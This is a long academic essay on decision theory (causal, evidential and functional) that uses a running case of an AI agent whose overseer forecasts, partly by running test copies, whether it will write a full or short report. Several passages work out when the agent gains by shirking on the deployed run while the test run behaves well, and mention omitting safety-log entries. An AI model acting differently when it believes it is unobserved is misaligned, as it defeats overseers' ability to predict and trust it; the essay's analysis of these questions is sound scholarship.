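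Neal uses this result against EDT. He thinks that only simulation could predict people almost perfectly, since a choice might depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks. One-boxing seems most compelling when the predictor is almost perfect, but CDT also recommends it in those cases, so its appeal there does not favour EDT. The argument is weaker for software, because an overseer might sometimes be able to prove what a program will output by analysing its code, without running a copy that could be unsure whether it is the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that an agent might identify with the prediction even then, because the prediction matches its behaviour exactly, though this requires the agent to take seriously the idea that it is part of the overseer's proof.

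Neal discusses AI participants only briefly. He notes that a digital agent in an artificial environment would be easy to copy exactly, and that running the copy on a faster computer would predict the agent perfectly. But he regards this as a different problem from the standard one, which is about people, and is not sure that the right decision would be the same. One difficulty is whether two identical runs are two conscious beings or one. If they are two, he asks whether a single computer that does every operation twice to catch errors also contains two. If they are one, he asks whether a barely perceptible difference in colour between their surroundings would make them two.

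Whether the agent and its copy are two beings or one may affect the argument. If they are two, the agent can ask which one it is, and CDT's recommendation depends on whether each cares about the other. If they are one, that being arguably writes both reports, so its choice causes the forecast as well as the effort. CDT would then recommend the full report even to a completely selfish agent.

### Imperfect and repeated simulations

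An overseer that simulates the agent may also be unreliable. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin, and on tails it simulates the agent and predicts that the agent will do what the simulation does. On heads it guesses at random.

Philosophers disagree about s, the probability an agent should assign to being the simulation. The disagreement comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether a woman wakes once or twice, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. In the agent's case, the overseer runs the simulation only if the coin lands tails. "Halfers" keep the probability of heads at one half, because the agent was sure to face the choice at least once either way. On tails, it is equally likely to be either run, so s is one quarter. "Thirders" weight each outcome of the toss by the number of runs it produces.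 They therefore consider the agent equally likely to be the deployed run after heads, the deployed run after tails, or the simulation after tails, so s is one third.

When the budget is worth 100 points, thirders and halfers both calculate that the full report is better. Suppose instead that it is worth only 2.5 points. An agent that always writes the full report gets the budget three quarters of the time, so its expected result is 0.75 × 2.5 − 1, or 0.875 points. An agent that always writes the short report can expect 0.625. A thirder calculates that the full report is better by about 0.17 points, while a halfer calculates that it is worse by 0.125. Only thirding leads to the better policy in this case.

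This is an instance of a general result that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997. When an agent's choices matter elsewhere only through exact copies, CDT combined with thirding always permits the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. In the report case, CDT with thirding also has the same threshold as EDT. A forecast with accuracy r is equivalent to running a copy with probability 2r − 1 and otherwise guessing at random, so for a thirder the full report is better when r exceeds 0.505.

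Another of Neal's cases shows that a theory can permit the best policy without requiring it. In this case, a predictor cannot simulate people perfectly, so it runs three simulations with some random variation and goes by the majority. In the report case, let p be the probability that each run writes the full report. The overseer grants the budget with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the agent's expected result is 100 times that probability, minus p.

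The best value of p is about 0.998, so the agent should very occasionally write a short report at random. This saves the deployed run some effort and rarely affects the forecast, because a single short report changes the majority only if the other two test runs disagree. The gain over always writing in full is less than a thousandth of a point. With Neal's payoffs, it is eight cents on a million dollars. Neal thinks even this tiny gain refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must make a single choice.

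From the agent's own point of view, it has a probability of three quarters of being one of the three test runs. Under CDT, its gain from writing the full report is therefore:

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 100 − ¼

This is zero when p is about 0.998. If the agent considers a slightly higher or lower p, the formula gives it a reason to move back, so the best policy is stable. But when p is 0, the formula gives −¼. An agent that expects every run to write a short report can't change the majority by itself, so it has a reason to write one too. CDT therefore permits one policy worth about 99 points and another worth nothing. Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma where one twin's behaviour resembles a majority vote among simulations of the other. Both the best policy and always defecting are stable there.

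Cooper and colleagues also extend the approach to systems that are not copies of the agent, provided their behaviour depends smoothly on the agent's policy. If the agent has suitable beliefs about which system it is, CDT still permits the best policy. The approach can fail if the dependence has jumps. For example, an overseer might read off the agent's probability of writing a full report and grant the budget only if that probability is above a fixed cut-off. They prove that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of such beliefs makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

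Even a trivial difference between copies can change what CDT recommends. If two twins wear different-coloured shoes, each can see which one she is, and CDT recommends defecting, although the colour doesn't affect how either of them reasons. Cooper and colleagues can avoid this only by allowing a twin to give some credence to being the other one, even though she can see the colour of her own shoes.

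### Functional decision theory

Under the previous approach, the agent influences either the forecast or the deployed run's report, depending on which run it is. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent treats its decision as fixing both at once. *Functional Decision Theory* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017) sets out the theory and compares an agent and its predictor to two calculators working out the same sum. Neither calculator influences the other, but their agreement is no coincidence. If the sum had a different answer, both displays would be different.

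Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, state the rule as considering which output of one's decision function, rather than which physical action, would lead to the best outcome. Formally, FDT resembles the version of CDT that uses imaging. The difference is in what the agent supposes. Under CDT it supposes that it performs act A. Under FDT it supposes that its decision procedure, f, has A as its output:

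U(A) = Σ Pᶠ⁼ᴬ(W) × V(W), summed over possible worlds W

In the report case, if the procedure outputs "full", the test run writes the full report, the overseer grants the budget and the deployed run finishes with 99 points. If it outputs "short", the deployed run gets nothing. FDT therefore recommends the full report, whether or not the runs care about each other and even if the agent knows which run it is. In the twin prisoner's dilemma it recommends sending, which leads to 100 points instead of 1. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that the agent controls the output of its own algorithm and, because its twin implements the same algorithm, also controls what its twin does.

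Unlike EDT, FDT gives no weight to correlation alone. In the smoking case, a person's genes would be the same whatever their decision procedure output, so FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. If the overseer bases its prediction only on which company built the agent, FDT arguably agrees with CDT about the report too.

The theories also give different recommendations when the agent can see its balance. Suppose the overseer shows the copy a balance of 100 points and grants the real budget only if the copy still writes the full report. The deployed agent then sees a balance of 100 points too. CDT and EDT both recommend the short report, but FDT recommends the full one, because agents whose procedure outputs "short" in this situation usually don't get the budget.

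### Supposing that a computation came out differently

To apply FDT, an agent has to know what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output. If the procedure is a deterministic program that outputs "full" when given the report case, then it is a mathematical fact that it does so, just as it is that 6,288 plus 1,048 is 7,336. To evaluate the short report, the agent must suppose that this fact is false. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible suppositions counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such conditionals.

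Lewis's account of counterfactuals does not readily extend to such cases. On his ranking, the closest world where the deployed run writes a short report contains a tiny violation of the laws of nature, perhaps a flipped bit. But a flipped bit only makes the hardware depart from the program, and doesn't change what the program outputs when it runs correctly. No possible world contains a different correct output for the same program and input, so there are no such worlds to rank by similarity.

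Several philosophers have added impossible worlds to the ranking, but they then have to decide how much of the rest of mathematics changes in each one. Lewis chose his priorities by checking them against counterfactuals that people confidently accept, but people have few confident opinions about what would be true if a sum had a different answer. The opinions they do have may not suit FDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world where that sum has a different answer, and he ends up with one whose laws of nature are radically unlike ours and which may contain no atoms.

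Schwarz raises further problems. Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, it would be true both that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing and that it would contain a million. Schwarz also objects that an agent no longer has coherent probabilities if it remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.

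His third problem is that a supposition about a procedure in general is not about any particular time or place, so it is unclear how far its effects extend. If the agent's procedure had output "short" in the report case, it might also have omitted entries from a safety log in a similar task. In that case, the agent might have to write the full report because of the consequences of an incomplete log in the other task.

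Kocurek offers the best reply in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, despite favouring CDT. The suppositions are impossible only if "the agent's procedure" refers to the particular function the agent actually has. The phrase can instead refer to whichever procedure the agent has in each possible world. Supposing that the agent's procedure outputs "short" then means supposing that the agent has a different procedure, which is possible. Schwarz had asked why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use an ordinary supposition of this sort. Kocurek thinks this reading preserves FDT's main verdicts and suits most people, who don't know what procedure they follow.

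It may not suit AI agents as well. As Kocurek points out, an artificial agent with access to its own source code may be certain which function it runs, and may keep that certainty while supposing that the function gives a different output, which makes the supposition impossible again. An agent could arguably be certain of this without understanding the function, if it knew that a particular file of weights determined its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT partly for agents like these.

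Kocurek's reading also leaves open when the procedure would have been different. If the agent had always had a procedure that outputs "short", the overseer's copy would have had it too, and there would be no budget. But if something had altered the procedure after the overseer made the copy, the forecast would still have been "full". Lewis's ranking seems to favour the later change, because that change keeps more of the past exactly as it was, and then the short report is better. FDT's verdict requires specifying the earlier change, which in the simple causal model of the report case means intervening on the agent's training instead of on its report.

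Some agents do need impossible suppositions, but Kocurek argues that these need not make the probabilities incoherent for the theorist who describes the agent. The agent's words for "not" and "and" may work differently from the theorist's, so a contradiction in the agent's language need not be one in the theorist's. Kocurek also suggests that AI agents might learn from experience which of these dependencies are worth relying on, but accepts that the theory is incomplete.

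### Which systems run the same procedure

FDT also requires there to be a fact about which other systems run the agent's procedure. MacAskill doubts there is one, even for simple machines. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign when the ordinary one doesn't, and vice versa. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out each answer and then shows its negative. If the sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is right.

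He applies this to a predictor that simulates the agent. Whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm depends on how one interprets the predictor's physical states, so there may be no fact about what FDT recommends. Very loose interpretations create a further problem, because if part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's procedure, a different output from the agent would change the economy too.

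A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, includes the practical reply that two systems count as the same if knowing the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. The foreign calculator passes this test. The test is informative only for computations hard enough to make a shortcut useful, but an agent that is still deliberating does not yet know its own output.

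This test seems too broad, because knowing whether someone has the smoking gene also helps you work out whether they will smoke, and FDT is supposed to ignore the gene. FDT's defenders could count only the help that comes from logic, not from observed correlations. But they would then need to say which logical connections hold between two physical systems, and MacAskill thinks that question has no definite answer.

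MacAskill also objects that FDT gives too much weight to small differences. In a series of systems running from a gene to a full simulation of the agent, each slightly more like the agent than the last, FDT must at some point switch from recommending the short report to recommending the full one. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by holding that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it. If the dependence varies by degrees, the switch occurs where the expected benefit from it exceeds one point, much as EDT's recommendation switches at an accuracy of 0.505. But nobody has yet shown how to measure the degree of dependence.

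### The blackmailer

Schwarz also has an objection to FDT that does not depend on these technical problems. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts who will pay with very high but imperfect accuracy, and you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is not one of your options.

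In MacAskill's version, the predictor runs a simulation of you. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly kill you if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100. The predictor has left a note explaining that it put the bomb there because its simulation of you took the right box. It makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends taking the left box, because if your decision procedure chose the left box, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen it too, and there would be no bomb. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100.

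The best reply is that followers of FDT almost never find themselves in these situations. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and that the blackmailer approaches exactly the people it expects to pay. If its error rate is e, people who would refuse lose $1 million with probability e, and people who would pay lose $1 with probability 1 − e. Refusing is the better policy only if e is less than about one in a million. With a less accurate blackmailer, FDT recommends paying. FDT therefore gives its most alarming advice, to accept ruin rather than pay $1, only when its followers will hardly ever have to act on it. A commenter on Schwarz's post, artifax, adds that if the predictor were infallible, no follower of FDT could be in such a situation.

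Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average across a population, but he would instead compare how well agents do in the decisions they actually face, however those decisions arose. By that standard CDT usually does better, though he admits he cannot prove that the standard is right. He also describes a case where FDT seems to do worse on either test. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and its followers have worse lives than followers of CDT.

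A LessWrong user called dxu, quoted by another commenter, defends FDT differently. dxu argues that a person facing the blackmailer should not assume the situation is real, because it may be only a hypothetical one that the blackmailer is considering, and the decision whether to pay determines which it is. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

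His answer is less convincing if the blackmailer predicts by running an exact copy. The copy then also receives the demand, and may be just as sure of being real. If the agent is uncertain which run it is, CDT permits either choice, provided that the test run cares about the deployed one. An agent that expects to refuse should conclude that it is the test run, because the blackmailer never approaches anyone whose copy refuses. Its refusal then prevents the blackmail. An agent that expects to pay is equally likely to be either run. It should pay, because refusing would risk a half chance of ruin for a half chance of saving $1.

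## Deterministic agents and bets on their own past

A copy of an agent predicts it well because the same program does the same thing given the same input. This determinism causes trouble for CDT even when nobody is predicting the agent. CDT compares what would happen if the agent performed each act. But if the past and the laws of nature fix the choice, any world where the agent acts differently has a different past or violates one of those laws.

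Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, follows the philosopher Cian Dorr in presenting the problem as four claims. Each seems true, but in a deterministic world they cannot all be:

1. If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken.
2. If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you had chosen differently, something that is true would have been false.
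4. If two things would each have been the case, so would anything that follows from both together.

If the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same, then by the fourth claim everything that follows from them would also have been the same, including the choice. This contradicts the third claim.

Lewis rejected the first claim because he ranked a small breach of law as a smaller departure from the actual world than a long stretch of different history. Gallow finds this hard to accept, because it means that deciding not to read his paper would have had profound implications for fundamental physics. Dorr instead rejects the second claim, so on his view a different choice would have required slightly different initial conditions. Rejecting the third would make counterfactuals useless for decisions, since nothing would depend on what anyone chose.

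### What fixes a program's output

A language model, for example, calculates a probability for every next word or word fragment. The system then picks one with a pseudo-random number generator, whose numbers all follow from a starting value called the seed. If the weights, input and seed are the same and the hardware does the same arithmetic, the output is the same. So an agent that wrote the full report could have written the short one only if its weights, input or seed had been different, or if the hardware had behaved differently. As before, Lewis's ranking puts a hardware fault first.

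People can at most suspect that the past fixes their choices, while an agent with access to its own files could come close to knowing it. But this is weaker than knowing that nature is deterministic. The program fixes the output only if the hardware runs it correctly, and a stray particle can flip a bit in memory without breaking any law of nature. If the universe is deterministic, a different path for that particle would again require a different past or a broken law.

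An agent that samples its output can still be deterministic. If the system draws the random seed before the agent starts, even from physical noise, the seed is part of the past that determines the output. The past leaves the output undetermined only if the system draws fresh noise while the agent writes and that noise is truly random. Output can also vary on hardware that is working correctly. Computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which may occasionally change the next word.

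An agent that knows its weights, input and seed may therefore be only nearly certain that they fix its output. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, describe a similar state of mind, though not in software. Someone certain of laws that are deterministic except for an occasional chance event might be only 99 per cent confident that the past determines a particular act. Whether the remaining 1 per cent matters is one of the harder questions about their theory.

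### Ahmed's bet

Ahmed used determinism to construct a bet that CDT seems to get plainly wrong. In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it, and Suzie must choose one of two bets on P. Billy tells her that P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Suzie believes him. She also believes that the past determines everything she does, and that she is still free to take either bet.

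| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false. If Suzie's confidence in P is p, Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10. Under CDT, she uses the same p for both bets because she can't affect the past, so she should take Bet 1.

But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out in advance, and a bookmaker could take a dollar from her every time she followed CDT. EDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, so it recommends Bet 2.

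The paper makes P precise so that Lewis's account clearly applies. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that Suzie now makes the hand movement that signals Bet 2. The closest world where she makes the other movement matches ours until just before she moves, when a small miracle (Lewis's term for a breach of the actual laws) changes what she does. The two worlds therefore match in 10 million BC, so P has the same truth value in both. In that closest world, Suzie takes Bet 1 even though the past and the actual laws required Bet 2, and she wins $10.

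A similar bet would work for a software agent, although the paper doesn't discuss one. Let P be the proposition that the agent's weights, input and seed are ones that make its program output "Bet 2" if it runs correctly. The agent's output cannot change what the system loaded beforehand, so CDT recommends Bet 1. FDT recommends Bet 2 because it evaluates each bet by supposing that the program itself outputs that bet.

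The paper also argues that Bet 1 is a bet against the laws of nature. In the worlds that a causalist considers when evaluating Bet 1, it wins $10 only where a miracle has occurred, and Suzie is certain there are no miracles. For a software agent, Bet 1 is a bet on a hardware fault. Suppose half of all agents are programmed to take Bet 1 and half to take Bet 2, and that in each group a fault reverses the output with probability f. Agents that take Bet 1 then average 11f − 1 dollars, which is positive only if f is greater than 1/11.

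### Can a causalist avoid taking Bet 1?

A causalist might say that the table is misleading because Suzie is certain that she will not win or lose $10. Her real options would then be losing $1 and winning $1, and CDT would recommend winning $1. The paper replies that this simplification is inconsistent with CDT. CDT's formula weights the $10 win by her confidence that P would be true if she took Bet 1. This confidence equals her confidence in P itself, which is above zero until she knows what she will do.

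Another response is that Suzie's choice does influence the past. Some philosophers define a cause as something an agent could use to control its effect. On that definition, her choice arguably causes the earlier state that determines it, and CDT recommends Bet 2. But the definition also implies that in a deterministic world, every human action influences the distant past. According to the paper, this stretches the word "causation" too far, though anyone willing to accept it can keep CDT.

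Causalists might accept this loss, since they already accept that two-boxers end up poorer when a predictor is infallible. The paper answers that people's intuitions differ between the two cases. Many think two-boxing is right even when the predictor is infallible, but everyone who heard about Suzie, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causalists among them insisted that CDT must recommend it too. The poll was informal, but it suggests that causalists find Bet 1 hard to defend. The paper adds that believing in determinism is not eccentric, unlike believing in infallible predictors.

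Finally, a causalist might object that CDT has no advice for an agent whose past determines its act, because such an agent isn't free. The paper replies with a version of the bet that needs only chancy laws. Suppose that a proposition Q about the past indicates Suzie's choice correctly 80 per cent of the time. Q is usually true when she takes the second option and usually false when she takes the first. The first option wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not, while the second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. CDT favours the first option because it pays $2 more whether or not Q is true. But if Q is equally reliable for both choices, the first option loses 20 cents on average and the second gains 20 cents.

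This version covers an agent whose output depends partly on true chance, but it is much less persuasive than the original. It is an ordinary Newcomb problem with an 80 per cent accurate predictor, so causalists can give their usual answer that people who chose the second option had luckier pasts. They can't give that answer as easily for the original bet, because no one who takes Bet 1 ever wins.

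### Elga's two problems

Ahmed's criticisms apply to particular versions of CDT, which leaves open whether a causalist could adopt a better one. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a very large class would help. These theories value each act by its expected result on the supposition that the agent performs it. They may use any method of supposing that produces coherent probabilities and makes the act certain. The class includes EDT and versions of CDT that use counterfactuals, imaging or a single set of dependency hypotheses.

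Elga describes two decisions in which an agent raises its hand or keeps it down. Let D be the hypothesis that certain deterministic laws hold, such as those of Newtonian mechanics. The agent thinks D is more likely true than false. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that the agent raises its hand.

- In the bet on the laws, raising the hand wins 1 if D is true, and keeping it down wins 1 if D is false.
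- In Newcomb's problem about the past, the agent gets a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus for keeping its hand down.

In the bet on the laws, the agent should apparently raise its hand, because its evidence favours D. In the other problem, a causalist wants it to keep its hand down, because it cannot affect H and the bonus is always extra. The following argument, a rearrangement of Elga's algebra, shows that no single method of supposing gives both results:

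1. The agent must keep its hand down for the bonus however small the bonus is. So H must be at least as probable supposing the hand stays down as supposing it goes up.
2. If the hand goes up and D is true, H is true. So supposing the hand goes up, H is at least as probable as D.
3. If the hand stays down and H is true, D is false. So supposing the hand stays down, "D is false" is at least as probable as H.
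4. Therefore "D is false", supposing the hand stays down, is at least as probable as D, supposing the hand goes up.

The two probabilities in the last step are the values of the two options in the bet on the laws, so keeping the hand down is at least as good as raising it, whatever the evidence for D.

Lewis's ranking gives the causalist's answer about the past but fails for the laws of nature. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) illustrates the failure with a scientist who must endorse or deny a deterministic theory in a paper and cares only about being right. Suppose she endorses the theory and it is true. In the closest world where she denies it, a miracle has occurred, so the theory is false there and her denial is correct. Denying the theory would never have been worse than endorsing it, so CDT permits her to deny it even if she is nearly certain it is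 true.

The same problem can arise for an AI agent, although none of these philosophers considers one. Suppose an overseer asks an agent whether its hardware is running its program correctly, and the agent wants only to give the right answer. Suppose also that it answers "yes" and there is no fault. On Lewis's ranking, if it had answered "no", there would have been a fault, so "no" would have been right. An agent that follows this version of CDT therefore never has a reason to prefer "yes", however good its evidence. Elga's proof also applies if D is the hypothesis that there is no fault and H is the hypothesis that the program specifies "yes".

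Elga concludes that a causalist must give up one of the two verdicts or abandon this class of theories. He thinks each option is defensible but, as a causalist himself, wishes he did not have to choose.

### Ignoring outcomes that the laws rule out

Some causalists deny that such cases are real decisions. James Joyce says that a person in Suzie's position could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better. He still thinks people can make real decisions in a deterministic world, as long as the outcomes do not depend on facts that determine the choice.

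Sandgren and Williamson object that people in such cases can still need advice. In one of their examples, state P determines that the agent takes the second option, while states Q and R each determine that it takes the first.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Second option | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is almost certain of Q and Ian is almost certain of R. Sandgren and Williamson think Barbara should take the second option and Ian the first, so telling both that there is nothing to decide ignores an important disagreement. The objection seems stronger for a software agent, because its overseer needs an output even if philosophers wouldn't call it a decision.

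Their own theory, Selective CDT, adds two steps before the usual calculation. The agent first excludes any combination of act and state that it is certain would break the laws of nature. Then, for each act, it adjusts its probabilities by assuming that the state does not rule out that act. In Ahmed's bet, P rules out Bet 1, so the agent assumes that P is false when it evaluates Bet 1, which is then worth −$1. It assumes that P is true when it evaluates Bet 2, which is then worth $1. Selective CDT therefore recommends Bet 2.

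Sandgren and Williamson distinguish this from EDT by their reason for excluding outcomes, which is that it is futile to try to bring them about, not that the act is evidence against them. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent knows of no outcome that would break the laws, so it excludes nothing and takes both boxes. Merely believing in determinism doesn't change this. The agent may know that some outcomes would require a miracle, but it can't exclude them until it knows which ones they are.

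Selective CDT does not solve the bet on the laws. In their later paper, Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to make the laws independent of the choice. One is to evaluate counterfactuals with impossible worlds, where the past and laws are the same as ours but the agent does something else. The other is to read the scientist's claim as being about the laws of the actual world, so that a miracle in some other world doesn't affect whether she is right.

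Both changes bring back Ahmed's problem if the agent otherwise follows ordinary CDT. For example, suppose a bet loses $10 if you actually take it and would win $100 if you actually don't. CDT recommends betting if you think you are unlikely to bet. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine their treatment of the laws with Selective CDT, which excludes the $100. This combination avoids Elga's proof because it does not give the usual causal answer to his problem about the past. The version with impossible worlds also falls outside the class of theories he considers.

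For deterministic software in the basic report case, Selective CDT seems to recommend the short report, since an overseer using statistics can make a mistake without breaking any law of nature. The case is harder if the overseer runs an exact copy of the agent. If the overseer then forecasts "full" and the agent writes the short report, one of the two runs must have had a fault. If the agent excludes outcomes that require a fault, it gets 99 points for the full report and nothing for the short one, so it should write the full report. If it includes those outcomes, the short report is better by one point.

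Sandgren and Williamson don't say which is right. A hardware fault breaks no law of nature, but they leave open whether an agent may exclude other outcomes that it believes cannot happen, such as ones an oracle has ruled out, and how certain it must be to do so. If it must be completely certain, no agent on real hardware could exclude a fault. If 99 per cent is enough, the recommendation switches at 99 per cent, and they acknowledge that such a threshold can look arbitrary because 98.99 per cent is hardly different.

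### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow wants to keep both of the claims that Lewis and Dorr divide between them, that the laws and the initial conditions would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. His examples are simpler than Ahmed's. An agent is certain that there are no miracles, and chooses between two bets:

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
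| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Bet A is obviously better. But if a different choice would have required a miracle, an agent that takes Bet A must conclude that Bet B would have paid $11, and an agent that takes Bet B must conclude that Bet A would have paid nothing. CDT therefore recommends Bet B either way. Dorr's view avoids this, but leads to the same bad advice if the bets are about initial conditions instead of miracles.

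Gallow evaluates counterfactuals with causal models. The choice does not influence whether there is a miracle, so a model of the first decision holds "no miracle" fixed, and Bet A is better by $9. A separate model holds the initial conditions fixed in the same way. But no correct model can include the choice, the initial conditions and miracles together, because Gallow requires that the variables in a model not overlap. This means at least that every combination of their values must be possible, and a different choice is impossible if the initial conditions are the same and there is no miracle.

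He has an independent reason for this requirement. Suppose a die lands on five, which is both high and odd. Without the requirement, he would have to accept that the die would still have been odd if it had not been high, or that it would still have been high if it had not been odd. Neither claim seems true.

The laws would therefore have been the same, and so would the initial conditions, but it does not follow that both would have been the same together. Gallow thus rejects the fourth claim listed at the start of this section. His theory leaves open whether one or the other would have been different, because no correct model contains all the relevant variables.

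This approach suggests that if an agent that knows it is deterministic software had written the other report, its hardware would have worked properly and its weights, input and seed would have been the same. The agent could then truthfully tell its overseer that its hardware is working, and CDT would favour that answer. In the report case, the forecast would also have been the same, so the short report is still better.

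Ahmed's original bet appears to remain a problem because its proposition P is about the distant past, which the choice does not influence. If a correct model can include both P and the choice, it holds P fixed, and CDT recommends Bet 1 as before. Gallow's account of counterfactuals gives better advice about his own two bets, but an agent may also need something like Selective CDT to refuse Ahmed's Bet 1.

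### Confidence that depends on the payoffs

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends CDT by challenging Elga's assumption that the agent has the same probabilities in both problems and only the payoffs differ. Fusco argues that learning the payoffs can change how confident the agent should be about what it will do. She treats the laws as a predictor of the agent's choice, so as the agent becomes more confident that it will choose an act, it should also become more confident that the laws predict that act.

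She illustrates this with a case from Gibbard and Harper. A man learns that Death is coming for him and has already written in an appointment book whether they will meet in Damascus or Aleppo. The book is almost certainly right about where he will go. The more he leans towards Damascus, the more confident he should be that Death wrote "Damascus", although he cannot change the entry. Brian Skyrms developed a version of CDT in which the agent revises its probabilities in this way as it deliberates.

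In the bet on the laws, an agent that leans towards raising its hand becomes more confident of H. In Newcomb's problem about the past, it leans towards keeping its hand down and becomes less confident of H. Elga's proof combines requirements from the two problems, but these requirements conflict only if they apply to the same initial probabilities.

Fusco's idea is easier to accept when the agent is software, though she doesn't apply it to AI agents. The description of the bet is part of the agent's input, which helps determine its output, so an agent that reads the payoffs learns something about what its own program will do.

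The defence has two limits. Elga considers a related proposal, in which the method of supposing varies with the decision, and points out that some decisions could combine a bet on the laws with a bet on the past. Such a decision would have one set of payoffs, so Fusco's approach may also need more work to handle it. Changing the probabilities also doesn't alter the advice about Ahmed's bet. As Suzie becomes certain that she will take Bet 1, her confidence in P falls to zero. Bet 1 is then worth −$1, but CDT values Bet 2 at −$10, so she still has no reason to change her mind.

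### Kment's rule

The philosopher Boris Kment proposes a rule that depends on whether the agent thinks facts beyond its influence determine its act. In Elga's rough summary, the agent evaluates each option after assuming that choosing it is compatible with every truth the agent cannot causally influence.

In Ahmed's bet, Suzie cannot influence the past or the laws of nature. Taking Bet 1 is compatible with them only if P is false, so she values it at −$1. Taking Bet 2 is compatible with them only if P is true, so she values it at $1 and takes it.

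This reply affects the report case more than the other replies do. Suppose the agent is certain that its weights, its input and other facts beyond its influence determine which report it writes. Writing the full report is then compatible with those facts only if the agent will write it. Evaluating the full report on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts is therefore the same as treating it as evidence, so the rule agrees with EDT and recommends the full report. If the agent is instead certain that nothing beyond its influence determines its choice, both reports are compatible with the facts. The assumption then adds no information, and the rule agrees with CDT.

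Applied literally, Elga's summary implies that an agent unsure whether it is deterministic would usually follow the evidential advice too. Suppose the agent initially considers the two reports equally likely, and the overseer is 90 per cent accurate whether or not the agent is deterministic. The full report is then better if the agent is more than about 2.5 per cent confident that facts beyond its influence determine its act. An agent that knew it ran as a program on reliable hardware would probably be well above that level, even after allowing for sampling and occasional faults. Neither Elga nor, by Elga's account, Kment draws this conclusion about software.

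## The view that the verdict is indeterminate, and how to act on it

More than fifty years of argument have not settled which report the agent should write, and some philosophers think, for different reasons, that neither side is simply right. Horgan's *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981) traces the difficulty to the word "would", because the counterfactuals an agent uses to compare its options are vague. Horgan first argued for one-boxing and later came to regard the dispute as a stalemate. Bales's *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* (2018) argues that the word "rational" is indeterminate between CDT and EDT. Spencer, in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (2019), thinks there is always a definite fact about what is rational, but that different quantities make acts rational on different occasions. Unlike Bales's view, his therefore gives a definite verdict in the report case.

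### Which "would" to act on

Horgan accepted Lewis's view that counterfactuals have both a standard and a backtracking reading. Applied to the report case, with an overseer whom the agent is certain is right, his argument for acting on the backtracking reading is roughly this:

1. The standard reading favours the short report, and the backtracking reading favours the full one.
2. Both readings are legitimate, so the agent needs a reason to deliberate with one of them.
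3. The standard reading keeps the same forecast for both reports, so one of the two outcomes it compares includes a mistaken forecast. The agent is certain that this outcome will not occur.
4. The backtracking reading pairs each report with the outcome that the agent will actually get if it writes that report.
5. The agent should therefore deliberate with the backtracking reading.

Horgan granted that the choice does not cause the forecast, but he thought another kind of dependence was at least as important. If the agent is certain that the forecast is right, whether it has the budget follows logically from which report it writes and what it already knows. The agent can know the overseer's record before it has any idea which report it will write, so this knowledge does not depend on a guess about its own choice.

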